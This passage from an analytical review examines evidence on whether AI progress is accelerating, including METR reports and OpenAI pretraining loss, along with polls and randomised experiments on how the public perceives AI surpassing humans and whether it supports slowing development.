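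A plausible rival explanation is that Anthropic's speed-up was a one-time gain from reasoning models, which reinforcement learning trains to work through problems step by step. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and AI agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's came in late 2025, so it may be the same gain arriving later. Epoch AI likewise dates the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models. It found no acceleration on one of its four measures, a coding test with only five attempts and no outside tools.

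If AI assistance is the main cause, progress should keep accelerating as the assistants improve, whereas a one-time change in training would leave progress faster but steady. A single year of data after the change is too little to tell which explanation is right.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's report as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He treats it as weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which progress would keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. Experiments need computing power, and a shortage could cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He calls an explosion "far from inevitable".

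OpenAI's data come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The model's loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next and N is the number of pieces. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is 2 in this case, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely options each time.

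*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Equivalently, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

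This too may partly be a delayed gain. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the benefits of that period's research all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, gives figures consistent with this, noting that GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly better than that of GPT-4, a model almost three years older. Mowshowitz also reports that Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

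Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a capability index as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, made the same point about such curves. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that two capability indices have no break in trend matching the one in OpenAI's losses. The sevenfold figure therefore doesn't mean that AI is becoming more capable seven times as fast.

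Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of its progress. Decrypt reported in October that the company had found no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview covered by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

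These accounts could both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could be doing a lot of the work while the overall rate of improvement stays the same. But the October account deserves more weight until the company publishes newer figures, because it came with measurements and the November one was a remark in an interview.

### Researchers who want a slower pace

AI Futures' date of 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. But Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable systems.

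In 2023, by contrast, opinion was almost evenly split. Grace and colleagues asked researchers which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. Support for slowing down has probably grown since then, but the questions differ too much to measure the increase. Someone might favour a slower pace in 2026 because the current pace is much faster than it was in 2023.

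*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but didn't ask for the slowdown itself. Its 1,171 signatories were employees of frontier AI companies and included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the people best placed to see the next models therefore think they may need a way to delay them, though signing was voluntary, so the number of signatures doesn't show what share of employees agree.

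### Why success in one field dates the next one poorly

Even the researchers' combined forecast from 2023 puts 20 years between a 10% chance and a 50% chance. The dates given in late 2026 are closer together, but they come from a handful of people who follow the same news, and a single METR report led several of them to change their dates. For AI that can do the work of AI researchers, anything from 2027 to the late 2030s still seems defensible. Machines that do every job, including the physical ones, could take much longer.

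The order in which machines overtake people has been as hard to predict as the dates. A machine beat Lee Sedol at Go nineteen years after one beat Kasparov at chess, and Deep Blue's chess knowledge was of no use in Go. Researchers in 2023 expected machines to surpass people at writing novels long before mathematics. Ranking tasks by how hard people find them often gives the wrong order, as Kelly and colleagues' example of steaming coffee mugs illustrates.

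Today's models are more general than Deep Blue, so success in one subject is now better evidence of success in another. Patel cites AI's fast advance in mathematics as a major reason to expect rapid progress in AI research. According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a similar burst of discoveries in training methods could come as early as 2027. The comparison with mathematics is reasonable because a computer can score a new training method, although each trial takes far more computation than checking a proof.

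It's a longer step from there to surpassing the best experts in every field by 2030. A surgeon's mistake may take months to appear, and a hospital can't try an operation ten thousand times on the same patient. Surgery could follow mathematics quickly if automated researchers find ways to learn from much less feedback. Otherwise, the Navier–Stokes proof is almost no help in predicting when a robot will be able to take out an appendix.

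## What the public expects and wants, according to surveys

By autumn 2026, most Americans wanted AI development to slow down. They agreed much less about whether AI was overtaking people, partly because pollsters ask about that in so many different ways. YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026), from 21 November, is one of the clearest questions because it specifies both the task and the comparison with the best human mathematicians. But asking whether AI "will" be able to do this was already out of date, since OpenAI had published its Navier–Stokes proof ten weeks earlier. Most pollsters ask about "intelligence" or "thinking" rather than a specific task, and leave respondents to decide what those words mean.

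### Slowing down, pausing or stopping

*Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 18 September 2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though many were optimistic about scientific advances.

A Politico poll from the same week seems to contradict this. The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September. 48% said AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026).

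The choice of answers probably explains the difference. Politico asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, apparently with no option in between. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave people four options. 47% chose slowing down, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Many people who choose a pause over continued development would probably accept a slowdown instead.

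The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, drawn from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

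Support for slower AI development may depend on what people think they would give up. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. But in May 2024, Public First asked Americans to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if that let countries like China take the lead. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports that 43% chose the frontier and 35% chose responsible development.

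In the 2024 survey, only 23% thought trying to create superintelligence was a good idea, and 44% hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building it.

The Politico poll also asked about the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. According to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 17% of respondents called destruction "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant, 26% called it moderate, and 22% saw a very small risk or none. Among 2024 voters, 70% of Kamala Harris's supporters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk.

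It's unclear how large a risk these people had in mind. In Public First's 2024 survey, about 22% of Americans thought there was a more than 10% chance that a superintelligence would cause human extinction within 100 years. Fear may have grown a lot since then, but the two results aren't comparable, because someone could call a 5% chance of extinction "moderate".

Fear of AI is not always fear of being surpassed. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. The more common worry could be justified even if AI were not very capable.

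### Whether AI has already overtaken people

In July 2026 YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens whether AI currently thinks better or worse than various people. Compared with the average person, 33% said better, 29% worse and 25% about the same. The margin of error was about four points, so "better" and "worse" were effectively tied. Respondents rated AI highest on questions that need factual knowledge, where 44% put it above humans and 18% below. On creativity, 25% put it above and 37% below.

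Some of these answers reflect people's opinions of each other more than their opinions of AI. AI's lead over the average person was 4 points, but its lead was 13 over Democrats and 15 over Republicans. Supporters of each party were much more likely to rank AI above the other party than above their own.

Naming a job produces sharper differences. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* lists Americans' comparisons of AI with people who do each task professionally.

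| Task | AI better | About equal | AI worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 23% | 22% |
| Creating software | 29% | 24% | 27% |
| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 20% | 39% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 15% | 54% |
| Conducting therapy | 11% | 14% | 58% |

YouGov asked about professional drivers, not average ones, which may help explain the low rating for driving despite Waymo's crash record. Many respondents have also presumably never ridden in a driverless car.

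### When people expect to be surpassed

In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how likely it was that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people. No more than 30% chose any single answer (*How likely do you think it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will*, 2023).

A few weeks later, the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asked people when they expected advanced AI to arrive. The institute recruited 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023 to match the census on age, income, education and other traits. The median respondent expected AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. That put superintelligence in 2028, 19 years before the date AI researchers gave in October 2023 for machines outperforming people at every task.

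The AIMS survey didn't define AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. Its respondents expected AGI three years before human-level AI, although many definitions make the two nearly the same, and they expected superintelligence at the same time as human-level AI. They were probably reacting to the words themselves. A person could reasonably have expected superintelligence within five years if they took it to mean a chatbot that knows more facts than anyone.

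Public First asked in plainer language when an AI as smart as a human was likely to be developed. In 2024, 55% said by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% a year earlier. But 28% said it had already happened. They evidently had a lower standard than those who expected to wait another decade, so the total mixes different predictions.

Swedes were much more doubtful. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey sent to a random sample of 4,046 adults, of whom 1,026 completed it between June and October 2024. Respondents first said whether a development would ever happen, and only those who said yes gave a date.

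| Survey | What would have to happen | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS, US, 2023 | "Artificial superintelligence", undefined | Median of 5 years |
| Public First, US, 2024 | An AI as smart as a human | 55% by the end of the 2030s |
| Public First, US, 2024 | An AI at least ten times as intelligent as a human | About half by the end of the 2040s |
| Sweden, 2024 | Computers or robots do all types of jobs as well as humans | 13% within 10 years, 72% never |
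| Sweden, 2024 | Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 10% within 10 years, 66% never |

Swedes may be more sceptical than Americans, but differences between the surveys' questions could account for much of the gap. Respondents can more easily say "never" when they are asked about it directly. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that their question about jobs resembles the one about occupations, for which AI researchers also gave much later dates.

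More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than machines that could do every job as well as people (28%). It seems most likely that people thought of particular jobs when asked about jobs, but of films when asked about superintelligence. The answers could also be consistent, since a superintelligence might be unable to do some physical work, such as fixing a boiler.

### Whether opposition has grown

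In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 64% in the AP-NORC poll of September 2026. Most of that increase may come from differences in the answer options. In 2023, 19% were uncertain, while almost everyone in the 2026 poll gave an opinion. Among those with an opinion in 2023, 60% said "too fast", so the real rise could be as small as four or five points.

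Differences between pollsters can also hide a trend. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) cites a figure of 71% from a May Economist/YouGov poll. Comparing this with AP-NORC's 64% would suggest that concern fell over the summer, which is hard to believe given the news.

A question that one pollster repeats is a better guide to how opinion is changing. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. In September the figure was 53%. The September polls came just after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. Such warnings could have inflated the polls' results, but they had no visible effect on the answers to this question.

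Trust in companies has changed less. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still higher than in 2023 and 2024.

Support for strong measures was already high in 2023. In the AIMS survey, 69% backed a six-month pause in AI development and 63% backed a ban on AGI smarter than humans. These figures probably overstate firm support, because people tend to agree with survey statements. For example, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% agreed with a statement opposing it. These add up to 108%, so some people apparently agreed with both. A year later, when Public First asked about banning all new AI research, only 22% wanted a ban straight away and 35% called it a bad idea. That ban would be much broader than the measures in the AIMS survey, and Public First also let people say that a policy might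 become necessary later.

### Who supports slowing or banning advanced AI

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses the AIMS data to examine which attitudes predict support for restrictions. Respondents rated most statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Perceived risk is the average of four ratings: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the US and future generations. Support for bans is the average of three ratings, on banning AGI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train such systems and sentient AI.

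The table shows the results of a regression that estimates the link between each attitude and support, holding constant the other attitudes and people's age, gender, income, education, ethnicity, politics and exposure to AI.

| Attitude | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |
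| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |

The units are standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. On the seven-point scales, someone who rates the risk 1.6 points higher than an otherwise similar person rates their support for bans about one point higher. The full model accounts for 46% of the variation in support, while demographics, politics and exposure to AI account for only 6–8% on their own.

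Bullock and colleagues averaged the four risks, so their model can't show which one matters most. Respondents agreed most with harm to future generations (5.1 on average) and least with extinction (3.9). Many supporters of a ban may therefore have been thinking of dangers less dramatic than extinction.

People who said they trusted governments were less likely to support slowing AI, with a correlation of −0.28. They also tended to trust AI companies and AI itself. Trust in government goes with more support for restrictions only among people with similar levels of trust in AI companies and AI. Two of the three questions used to measure trust in government also asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust, the coefficients fell to 0.08. People may therefore support regulation partly because they believe it would work,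 whether or not they trust the politicians.

### Whether expecting AI to surpass people goes with worry

Thinking AI is risky is different from expecting it to surpass humans, and Bullock and colleagues left expected dates out of their model. The Sentience Institute suggests that people who expect advanced AI within five years will be more supportive of AI laws. That's plausible, but two medians and a set of approval ratings can't establish it without comparing support among people who expect superintelligence soon and people who don't.

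Fors Connolly and colleagues sorted respondents to the Swedish survey into groups with similar answers. In the optimistic group, 47% of the sample, 11% expected uncontrollable superintelligence and 21% expected a very large rise in unemployment. In an ambivalent group, 42% of the sample, the shares were 65% and 70%. People who expected superintelligence were therefore more likely to expect other harms. But the superintelligence question described machines "beyond human control", which is already a threat, and the researchers left the more neutral question about jobs out of this analysis. The results show that people with one fear about AI are more likely to have others, but they don't show that people who expect AI to surpass humans are more afraid.

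Among respondents who expected machines to do every job, those who expected it sooner also tended to expect unemployment to rise sooner, with a correlation of 0.41. The correlation with expecting living standards to rise sooner was higher, at 0.57. Early dates seem to reflect a belief that everything about AI, good and bad, will happen quickly.

Comparisons between groups of Americans are inconsistent too. A higher opinion of AI goes with less worry when one compares parties but more worry when one compares ages. In a poll from May and June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that Republicans rated AI's reasoning more highly than Democrats did, and in September they were less likely to say AI was developing too fast. Adults under 45 also rated AI's reasoning more highly than older people did, but the AP-NORC poll found more concern about the speed of AI's development among people under 30 than among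 those over 60. Party loyalty and young people's job prospects may affect these worries more than beliefs about what machines can do.

People can also think advanced AI is coming and still want to restrain it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigned for a pause in 2023, found that Americans saw advanced AI as inevitable. Yet nearly three-quarters wanted its development to be slow and heavily regulated, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove it safe. These totals don't show whether the people most sure it was inevitable were less likely to support a pause.

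Even a strong correlation within one survey wouldn't show what causes what. Fear of AI may lead people to want a ban. But someone who dislikes technology companies might agree with any statement that AI is dangerous and any proposal to restrict it. Seeing a friend lose a job to AI might also make someone both more impressed by AI and more hostile to it. Separating these explanations takes an experiment that changes what some people expect but not others.

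## Experiments on how the expectation changes threat, acceptance and policy views

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who reads a message about AI. The groups are otherwise alike on average, so a difference in their later answers comes from either the message or luck, and researchers can calculate how often luck alone would produce a difference that large. But they can't make people believe the message. If people who read a forecast of mass job loss by 2030 answer like those who didn't, the expectation may not matter, or the readers may not have believed the forecast.

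### Telling people when AI will arrive

In March 2024, political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the most direct test of timelines. They randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected machines to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. Each of these groups was given a different date: 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group got no date.

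According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, people who read any of the three forecasts were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but they wanted the same policies.

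The experiment was big enough to detect a large effect of the message. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the standard error of the difference between two groups was √(2/610), or 0.057 standard deviations. A true difference of 0.16 standard deviations would then have been statistically significant about 80% of the time.

Menon and Zhang's experiment is a much weaker test of the expectation itself than of the forecast text, because reading the forecasts hardly changed people's estimates of when job losses would happen. Suppose a forecast convinces one reader in ten, and being convinced raises a person's support for limits on automation by half a standard deviation. Average support then rises by only 0.05 standard deviations, which this experiment would probably miss. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a short text with a date in it doesn't change policy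 views, but people who came to expect machines to take their jobs within four years might still respond differently.

Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that people may have found it more credible than a warning of imminent disruption. That is plausible for the 2026 forecast, which was less than three years away, but they didn't test how credible people found each date. The 2030 forecast may have seemed less far-fetched, since the median respondent to the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey expected human-level AI within five years. Still, people may expect human-level AI long before they expect it to replace nurses, just as AI researchers gave much later dates for automating occupations than for automating tasks.

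Luck could also explain the 2060 result. Three independent comparisons with a control group would produce at least one false positive about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). Even if the effect is real, the 2060 forecast may not have had a larger effect than the others. With groups of this size, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations is statistically significant and one of 0.10 isn't, though the two are nearly the same.

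The simplest way to test the credibility explanation would be to ask readers how believable they found the forecast. Repeating the experiment now would help too, since a date four years away may be easier to believe after the mathematical results of 2026 than it was in March 2024.

Short texts don't seem to change experts' minds either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a study of people with a master's-level understanding of machine learning or at least a year of relevant work. They rated their agreement with statements about AI before and after reading a short argument. None of the arguments changed their ratings significantly. Some participants may have repeated their first answers to appear consistent, a problem that Menon and Zhang avoided by comparing different people.

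### Warnings about present harm and catastrophe

Messages about current uses of AI can change people's policy views. In two of the experiments in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections were more likely to support a complete stop to AI development and gave more priority to safety over innovation. Even in one control group, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported a ban on AI.

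This doesn't show that fear of being surpassed affects policy views, because a campaign can deceive voters with a fairly crude fake. It does suggest that a few paragraphs can change opinions about AI policy, so Menon and Zhang's null result may need another explanation. Unlike a story about cheating, a forecast of "transformative AI" has no culprit or victim.

Some critics worry that warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with three experiments on 10,800 people in the US and UK. A control group read no headlines. Each of the other groups read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite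 real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the sets differed in content but not tone.

The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how they changed.

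| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change after catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
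| Impact if they happen (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values are adjusted because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, 69 tests of effects that don't exist would give three or four false positives on average. The only clearly significant change is the first in the table, a rise. The one fall just misses significance and didn't recur in the larger third experiment, so these results give the distraction hypothesis little support.

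But a reader can rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas newspapers and parliaments have limited space and time and have to prioritize. The experiments show that catastrophe headlines don't make individual readers care less about present harms, at least right after reading, but they can't show whether a year of such headlines would change which AI laws politicians work on.

People who rate a risk higher may not act on it either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation because people are reluctant to think about death, struggle to grasp exponential growth, and see no connection with their own lives. Some of the team work for advocacy groups that want the public to engage with AI, so they have an interest in finding a better message. But their explanation fits the results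 of Hoes and Gilardi, whose participants consistently thought present harms more likely than catastrophe.

### Claims that AI is better than people

The startup Artisan AI advertised its artificial worker with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans". The American Marketing Association's *Think Twice Before Marketing AI as "Better than Humans"* summarises four experiments on advertising that presents AI as superior to humans. Such claims led consumers to see AI as a threat to humanity, think less of the brand and be more inclined to boycott it.

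Consumers who were already very anxious about AI reacted most strongly, and those with little anxiety reacted neutrally. This part of the result is less certain because researchers can randomly assign people to an advert but not to a lasting level of anxiety. For example, anxious people may also have less secure jobs, and that, rather than their anxiety, could be what makes the advert unpleasant.

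The researchers then added a message saying that the AI isn't conscious and is better only at particular tasks. This reduced the perceived threat, even though the advert still claimed superiority. People may worry little about a machine that beats them at one thing unless they take it as a sign that machines will surpass them at everything. But the message also denied consciousness, and that alone may have reduced the threat. The message would also be hard to use honestly for a system whose makers are trying to build AGI.

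*How AI-induced existential threats affect consumer skepticism toward corporate marketing communications* reports a survey and four experiments in hospitality and tourism. Consumers who felt that AI threatened human existence became more sceptical of corporate marketing, such as adverts for travel packages and hotels' accounts of their socially responsible work.

*Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace* randomly assigned 314 people to read or not read stories in which AI takes control from people. The stories increased anxiety about losing a job to AI. The size of the effect depended on how useful people thought AI was, but not on how easy they found it to use. A follow-up survey of 1,189 people found that those who saw AI as having more control over humans were also more anxious about being replaced, though it can't show which came first.

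These stories combine superior ability with power over people. A machine can diagnose better than every doctor while the patient still makes the decision, and a fairly crude program can have the power to reject a loan. An experiment that varied the two separately could show which makes people anxious.

### The wording of a job-loss forecast

The same forecast can seem more or less threatening depending on how it is presented. *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments in China. In most of them, participants read an invented forecast that AI would replace 58% of human jobs by 2033. One version listed industries that would lose jobs, while the other gave a percentage for each industry, such as 8% from logistics and 7% from manufacturing, adding up to 58%.

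People who saw the percentages felt less threatened. The table gives average threat on a seven-point scale in four of the experiments. The last column gives Cohen's d, calculated here from the published figures as the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Experiment | People | Threat with industries only | Threat with percentages | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
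| 2 | 266 | 4.86 | 4.27 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 266 | 4.71 | 4.24 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 268 | 4.65 | 4.19 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 264 | 4.60 | 4.21 | 0.36 |

These differences are modest. If answers follow a bell curve and d is 0.4, there is about a 61% chance that a random person who saw only the industries would feel more threatened than a random person who saw percentages. If the wording had no effect, the chance would be 50%. But the effect appeared in all seven experiments. In the fourth, people who saw percentages were given a slightly worse forecast, 59% instead of 58%, and still found it less threatening.

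Wu and colleagues think that people treat each industry in a list as further evidence for the forecast, but average the numbers when they see percentages. The average of seven numbers around 8% is small. In experiment 4, people who saw percentages rated the chance of AI unemployment at 57 out of 100, and the others rated it at 62. The researchers didn't randomise these estimates, so they can't rule out that feeling less threatened lowered people's estimates.

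Another explanation is that readers misunderstood the percentages. Someone who reads "8% from logistics" may think that only 8% of logistics jobs will disappear, a much milder forecast. Experiment 3 used just two groups of industries, with 28% and 30%, to try to rule out an effect of small numbers. But both figures are only about half of 58%, so misreading them could still make the forecast seem milder. A better test would give the share of jobs lost *within* each industry, with figures close to 58%.

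The wording also affected support for AI. In the sixth experiment, people who saw percentages were more supportive of AI research and development, and in the seventh they were more willing to recommend jobs that involve working with AI. These results seem to conflict with Menon and Zhang's, but the policies were different. Supporting AI research is close to expressing an attitude towards AI, while a universal basic income raises questions about taxes and welfare, on which many Americans already have firm views.

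The effect of the wording may depend on personality. In the fifth experiment, the wording had a clear effect on people who tolerate ambiguity well (a difference of 0.66 points) and no significant effect on those who don't (0.12 points). People with little tolerance for ambiguity felt more threatened in general, which may be why reassuring details had little effect on them.

Dinh (2025), in *Opportunity or threat?*, studied whether people think AI's abilities are fixed or can change, and found a different pattern. Someone who thinks the abilities can change has less reason to expect AI to stop where it is. Among people who avoid risk, those who thought AI's abilities could change were more likely to see it as a threat. The belief made no difference to whether people with less need for predictability thought AI might replace them.

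Uncertainty-averse people were the ones affected in Dinh's study and the ones unaffected in Wu's. The results are compatible, because one concerns a belief about AI and the other the wording of a forecast. But they leave it unclear which kind of person is generally more sensitive to messages about AI's future.

### Whether superior ability wins acceptance

Fear and acceptance of AI aren't simple opposites, and people don't always prefer a machine when shown evidence that it is better. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Jackson Lu of MIT and colleagues, combines 163 studies covering 82,078 participants. It finds that people prefer AI when they think both that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't require attention to them as individuals.

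When both conditions held, people on average preferred AI (d = 0.27). Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50). MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) says people tend to favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection and sorting large datasets, but resist it for therapy and job interviews. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) adds that patients often prefer a human doctor even when AI is more accurate at finding skin cancer in images.

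Acceptance of AI may therefore lag far behind its ability in medicine and keep pace with it in accounting. However, the tasks in the meta-analysis differ in more than how much personal attention they need. Fraud detection and therapy, for example, also differ in who suffers from a mistake and whether anyone enjoys the human contact. The comparison doesn't show that convincing people of AI's ability at a task would make them accept it for that task.

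Another meta-analysis suggests that resistance is fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed two decades of experiments with 76,142 participants and found an average aversion of d = −0.21. Aversion was smaller in more realistic studies. It was also close to zero in the most recent years, especially when people judged AI's competence or performance. The decline would make sense if people have noticed that AI has improved, but the subjects and methods of experiments also changed over those years.

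The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. Lu and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body, while Zehnle and colleagues found that robots got the most negative responses. Both used more than 400 effect sizes, so small samples can't easily explain the conflict. It may come from which studies they included, since people are unlikely to respond to a robot waiter the way they respond to a robot police officer. For the same reason, general claims about how people react to "AI" deserve some suspicion.

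People also judge AI more favourably when they don't have to act on its advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people rated AI and human advice about equally as bystanders, but preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it. This preference was weaker for decisions that felt distant from their own lives. Respondents to an opinion poll about AI's ability are also bystanders, so the poll may overstate how readily they would use AI themselves.

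*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) tests the effect of proof of performance more directly, in an experiment on lie detection. Participants guessed whether someone was lying and could then switch to an AI's guess. The more accurate they expected the AI to be, the more often they switched. On average, they overestimated the accuracy of the low- and medium-quality systems but judged the high-quality one about right. Disclosing the high-quality system's accuracy did not make people rely on it more, because they had already assumed it was that good.

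On this evidence, proof of AI's superiority matters only if it surprises people, so it could become less useful if most people come to assume that AI is very capable. However, participants stated their expectations at the end of the experiment, so some may have given answers that justified their earlier choices.

A record of improvement can also make AI more acceptable. In *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025) ran experiments, including some on tattoo design, with 905 participants. The preference for humans over AI was significantly smaller when both had improved over time than when both had always produced high-quality work. This is compatible with Dinh's finding that the capacity to change makes AI more threatening to some people, because the same person might happily use a system that keeps getting better and still worry about where that will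 lead.

People may also fear AI because they think it isn't good enough. Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people about AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*. Fear was higher where people thought AI fell short on traits the job needs, such as warmth or fairness. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a person who opposes AI judges may expect them to be worse than human judges.

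### Judging machines by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, show that people predict what AI will do from what they have seen it do, using a rule that works for other people. The rule is that someone who can solve a hard problem can probably solve an easy one, and someone who fails an easy problem will probably fail a hard one.

The researchers write the chance of success as p(θ, δ), which rises with the solver's ability θ and falls with the problem's difficulty δ. As an invented example, suppose a machine is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong machine solves 95% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, while a weak one solves 80% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones. After seeing one answer, an observer who applies the rules of probability should revise the even odds as follows.

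| Answer seen | Chance that the machine is strong | Expected success on another hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% |
| Hard problem, right | 78% | 59% |
| Easy problem, right | 54% | 47% |
| Hard problem, wrong | 27% | 34% |
| Easy problem, wrong | 20% | 30% |

It makes sense to be impressed when a machine solves a hard problem, and to doubt its ability when it fails an easy one, if the problems people find hard are also the ones the machine tends to get wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether this holds for ChatGPT by giving it and a group of people 414 questions from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT got 82% right and the people 67%, but ChatGPT was no more likely to fail the questions that people found hard than the ones they found easy.

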